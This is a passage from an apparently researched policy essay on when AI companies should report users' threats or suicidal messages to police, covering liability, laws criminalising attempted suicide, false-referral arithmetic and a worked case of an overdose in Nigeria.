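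Jeong thinks monitoring can add to a company's liability, because a court may see a company that screens conversations as in control of the danger. Jeong also distinguishes a company's threshold for reporting from its legal duty. A court could decide that OpenAI should have reported an account that didn't meet OpenAI's own threshold.

Jeong advises the company to settle beforehand who decides and how they weigh a threat's detail, the target's identity and the timing. The company should record the reasons and approvals in a form that nobody can alter later. This record would help it defend itself in either lawsuit.

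### Where an overdose can lead to prison

LifeLine International's *Decriminalise Suicide Worldwide* counts 25 countries that punish people for attempting suicide, with more than 850 million inhabitants, and another 27 where the law is unclear. The World Health Organization's estimate was at least 23. Both figures date from 2023, and courts have since ruled both against the offence and in favour of it. Kenya's High Court held it unconstitutional in January 2025, although it remains on the statute book (International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2026)). In May 2026, Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court restored the offence, which parliament had repealed in 2022, ruling that the repeal was contrary to Islam (Dawn's *Shariat Court reverses move to decriminalise death by suicide* (2026)). That ruling is under appeal.

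In these countries, a call for help can end in prosecution. 360info's *Suicide is not a crime* describes a disabled 38-year-old man in Malaysia whose family told the authorities about his erratic behaviour. The police arrested him, and in 2020 he was sentenced to six months in prison for attempting suicide. Malaysia has since repealed the law. IASP cites survivors in Ghana, Kenya and elsewhere who describe police at their hospital bedsides and being detained while still ill. It adds that fear of arrest affects whether people call an ambulance. The News' *Criminalising suicide* reports that psychiatrists in Pakistan have said the law makes hospitals involve the police.

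Laws that punish suicide attempts don't seem to prevent suicides. One study in IASP's review compared 20 countries that punish attempts with 20 that don't, and found no substantial evidence of consistently lower suicide rates. Another, covering 171 countries, linked such laws to higher rates. Comparisons between countries can't prove that the laws cause deaths. But underreporting is unlikely to explain the second finding, because families hide suicides where the law punishes attempts, which should make the recorded rates in those countries too low.

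### Persecution, abuse and police visits

Some users have more to fear from the police than from the emergency. In 2004 Yahoo gave Chinese investigators account information about Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed details of a censorship order to someone abroad, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo was responding to an official demand, but a company that volunteered a dissident's messages during a crisis could cause the same harm. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that security forces in several Middle Eastern and North African countries had searched LGBT people's phones and used private chats and photos to prosecute them. A gay man attacked at home in one of these countries could himself be prosecuted if the police saw his chat history.

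An abusive partner may read the victim's phone. In *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed and colleagues spoke to 89 survivors of partner abuse and professionals who work with them. Abusers often needed no special software, because they owned the phone, knew the password or forced their partner to reveal it. A saved conversation about leaving, or a crisis banner that appears while the abuser is watching, could therefore provoke an attack, as could an alert to a trusted contact if that contact is the abuser. An assistant should ask whether it is safe to talk, and a company should avoid sending written follow-ups to an account that someone else may control.

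Police welfare checks can also harm the people they are meant to protect. In January 2020, an RCMP officer in Kelowna, British Columbia, dragged the nursing student Mona Wang along a corridor during a wellness check. The officer later pleaded guilty to assault. That June, a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, 26, during another check. About one in five people fatally shot by police in the United States had a known mental illness, according to The Washington Post's database. The risk of an ordinary visit is probably small, though this evidence doesn't measure it. But trained counsellors usually manage without a visit, and the American 988 line reports that fewer than 2% of its calls need emergency services.

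### How many false referrals an accurate detector makes

Even a small risk per police visit matters if a company sends the police to thousands of harmless people. Suppose a service has 500 million users, and each year one in a million of them, or 500 people, tells the assistant about a real attack they plan to attempt. Suppose also that software catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, and that employees then read every flagged conversation, dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the real threats. This detector is probably better than any real one.

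| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Harmless users for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 499,999,500 | About 1 million |
| Flagged by software | 495 | About 500,000 | About 1,010 |
| Referred after human review | About 446 | About 5,000 | About 11 |

The review is affordable. At ten minutes a conversation, it would take about 83,000 hours a year, or roughly 50 full-time employees. But police would still visit about 5,000 harmless people a year. The number could be higher, because reviewers judge the same words as the software and may also misread a convincing joke. OpenAI recently made a little over 200 referrals a quarter, or about 800 a year, so it presumably refers far more selectively than the company in this example.

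Whether 11 false referrals for each real one are acceptable depends on what happens to the 11 people referred needlessly. Let *p* be the chance that a referred user is dangerous, *b* the chance that referring a dangerous user prevents a death, and *h* the average harm of a needless referral as a fraction of the harm of a death. Referring does more good than harm when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently when *p* > *h*/(*b* + *h*).

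Suppose *b* is 0.5. In a country where one needless visit in 1,000 ended in a death, *h* would be 0.001 and the company should refer anyone whose chance of being dangerous exceeded 0.2%. In a country where the police might torture a user for something else in the messages, *h* might be 0.1, and the threshold would rise to about 17%. Since *p* is about 8% in the example, the same file should go to the police in the first country but not in the second. This difference in risk is a much better reason to vary referrals by place than any difference between rescue statutes.

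The arithmetic is different for suicide because suicidal messages are so common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with 500 million weekly users would have 750,000 such users a week. The same software would correctly flag about 742,500 of them, along with about 499,000 others. Most flags would be right, but no emergency service could visit that many people, and the great majority would not be about to die. A visit could also harm people the software had correctly identified, especially where attempting suicide is a crime.

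### Four rules and an overdose in Nigeria

A woman in Ibadan, Nigeria, tells a general-purpose AI assistant that her brother took an overdose of tablets half an hour ago. He is drowsy, and she is afraid the police will arrest him if she calls anyone.

Her fear is reasonable. Nigeria's Criminal Code punishes attempted suicide with up to a year in prison, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). A senator who is also a doctor told colleagues in October that some survivors had later died by suicide in detention, and the health minister has complained that the police can arrest and prosecute people who are ill (Agbakwuru, 2026, in *Nigeria*). Yet a 2021 Nigerian law treats attempted suicide as a psychiatric emergency that needs immediate care.

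A company could handle her message under any of four rules.

| Rule | What the assistant tells her | What the company does with her message |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the strictest norm | To call the emergency services | Alerts the Nigerian authorities if she won't call |
| Follow local law only | That attempting suicide is a crime, and perhaps little else | Nothing, unless Nigerian law requires a report |
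| Apply the minimum plus local law | To get him medical help now, with basic first aid and accurate legal information if she asks | Nothing, unless Nigerian law requires a report |
| Leave referrals to human judgement | Whatever the model's general rules provide | An employee decides whether to contact anyone |

If a woman in Ibadan tells the assistant that her brother is suicidal, following the strictest norm could bring the police to his bedside. French law punishes people who ignore someone suicidal, on the assumption that whoever answers the call will treat him. An assistant that applied this duty in Ibadan would be doing so without the French ambulance service. "Strictest" is also ambiguous, because the strictest rescue law would require a report and the strictest privacy law might forbid it.

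An assistant that followed only local law would take her fear seriously. But if it refuses to help people conceal crimes, it might treat her message as a request to do so, and her brother could die while it lectured her. Local law also doesn't provide a single norm to follow, because the Criminal Code and the 2021 law conflict and penalties vary between states. The usual argument for deferring to a country's own choices is weaker here too, because the world's health ministers agreed in 2021 that decriminalising suicide was an effective way to prevent deaths, according to the mental health charity UnitedGMH (2024).

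The minimum plus local law gives her the best first reply, but it needs one change. Its first step is to contact the emergency services, and in Ibadan that could involve the police. Where such a call carries a known danger, the assistant should give a medical route first:

"Take him to the nearest hospital now, or call an ambulance if that's quicker. If he can't stay awake, lay him on his side. Don't make him vomit. Bring the packets, and tell the doctors what he took, how much and when."

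She can truthfully tell a call-taker what he swallowed without saying why. If she asks about the law, the assistant should tell her that prosecution is possible but that he needs treatment first. It mustn't dwell on the police so much that she decides to wait, because some common painkillers can destroy the liver days after the person seems better.

This rule doesn't settle what the company should do if she stops replying. A human reviewer can help decide, by weighing her fear of the police and trying to reach a hospital instead. But a reviewer would be a bad substitute for the first reply. Anthropic took more than three days to report the threat to its chief executive, and someone who has overdosed may have only an hour. A reviewer in Dublin may also know nothing about Nigerian law, and one who fears prosecution for staying silent has a personal reason to call the police.

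Reviewers therefore need a written presumption against telling the police about self-harm in countries that prosecute it, unless someone else is in danger. Alerting a hospital is better, but privacy law may restrict that too. The emergency clause in the American Stored Communications Act allows disclosure only to an American governmental entity, so if the Act applied, a company in San Francisco might need the woman's consent to send her words to a hospital in Ibadan. The assistant could ask for that consent and her address in its first few messages.

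The company would also have to keep its list of countries that criminalise attempted suicide up to date. A single judgment put Pakistan back on the list in May. Nigeria could leave it soon, because President Bola Tinubu sent the House of Representatives a decriminalisation bill in November (ChapiOdekina (2026), in *Tinubu transmits bill to Reps to decriminalise attempted suicide*). However, the president of the Senate still wants survivors to face prison.
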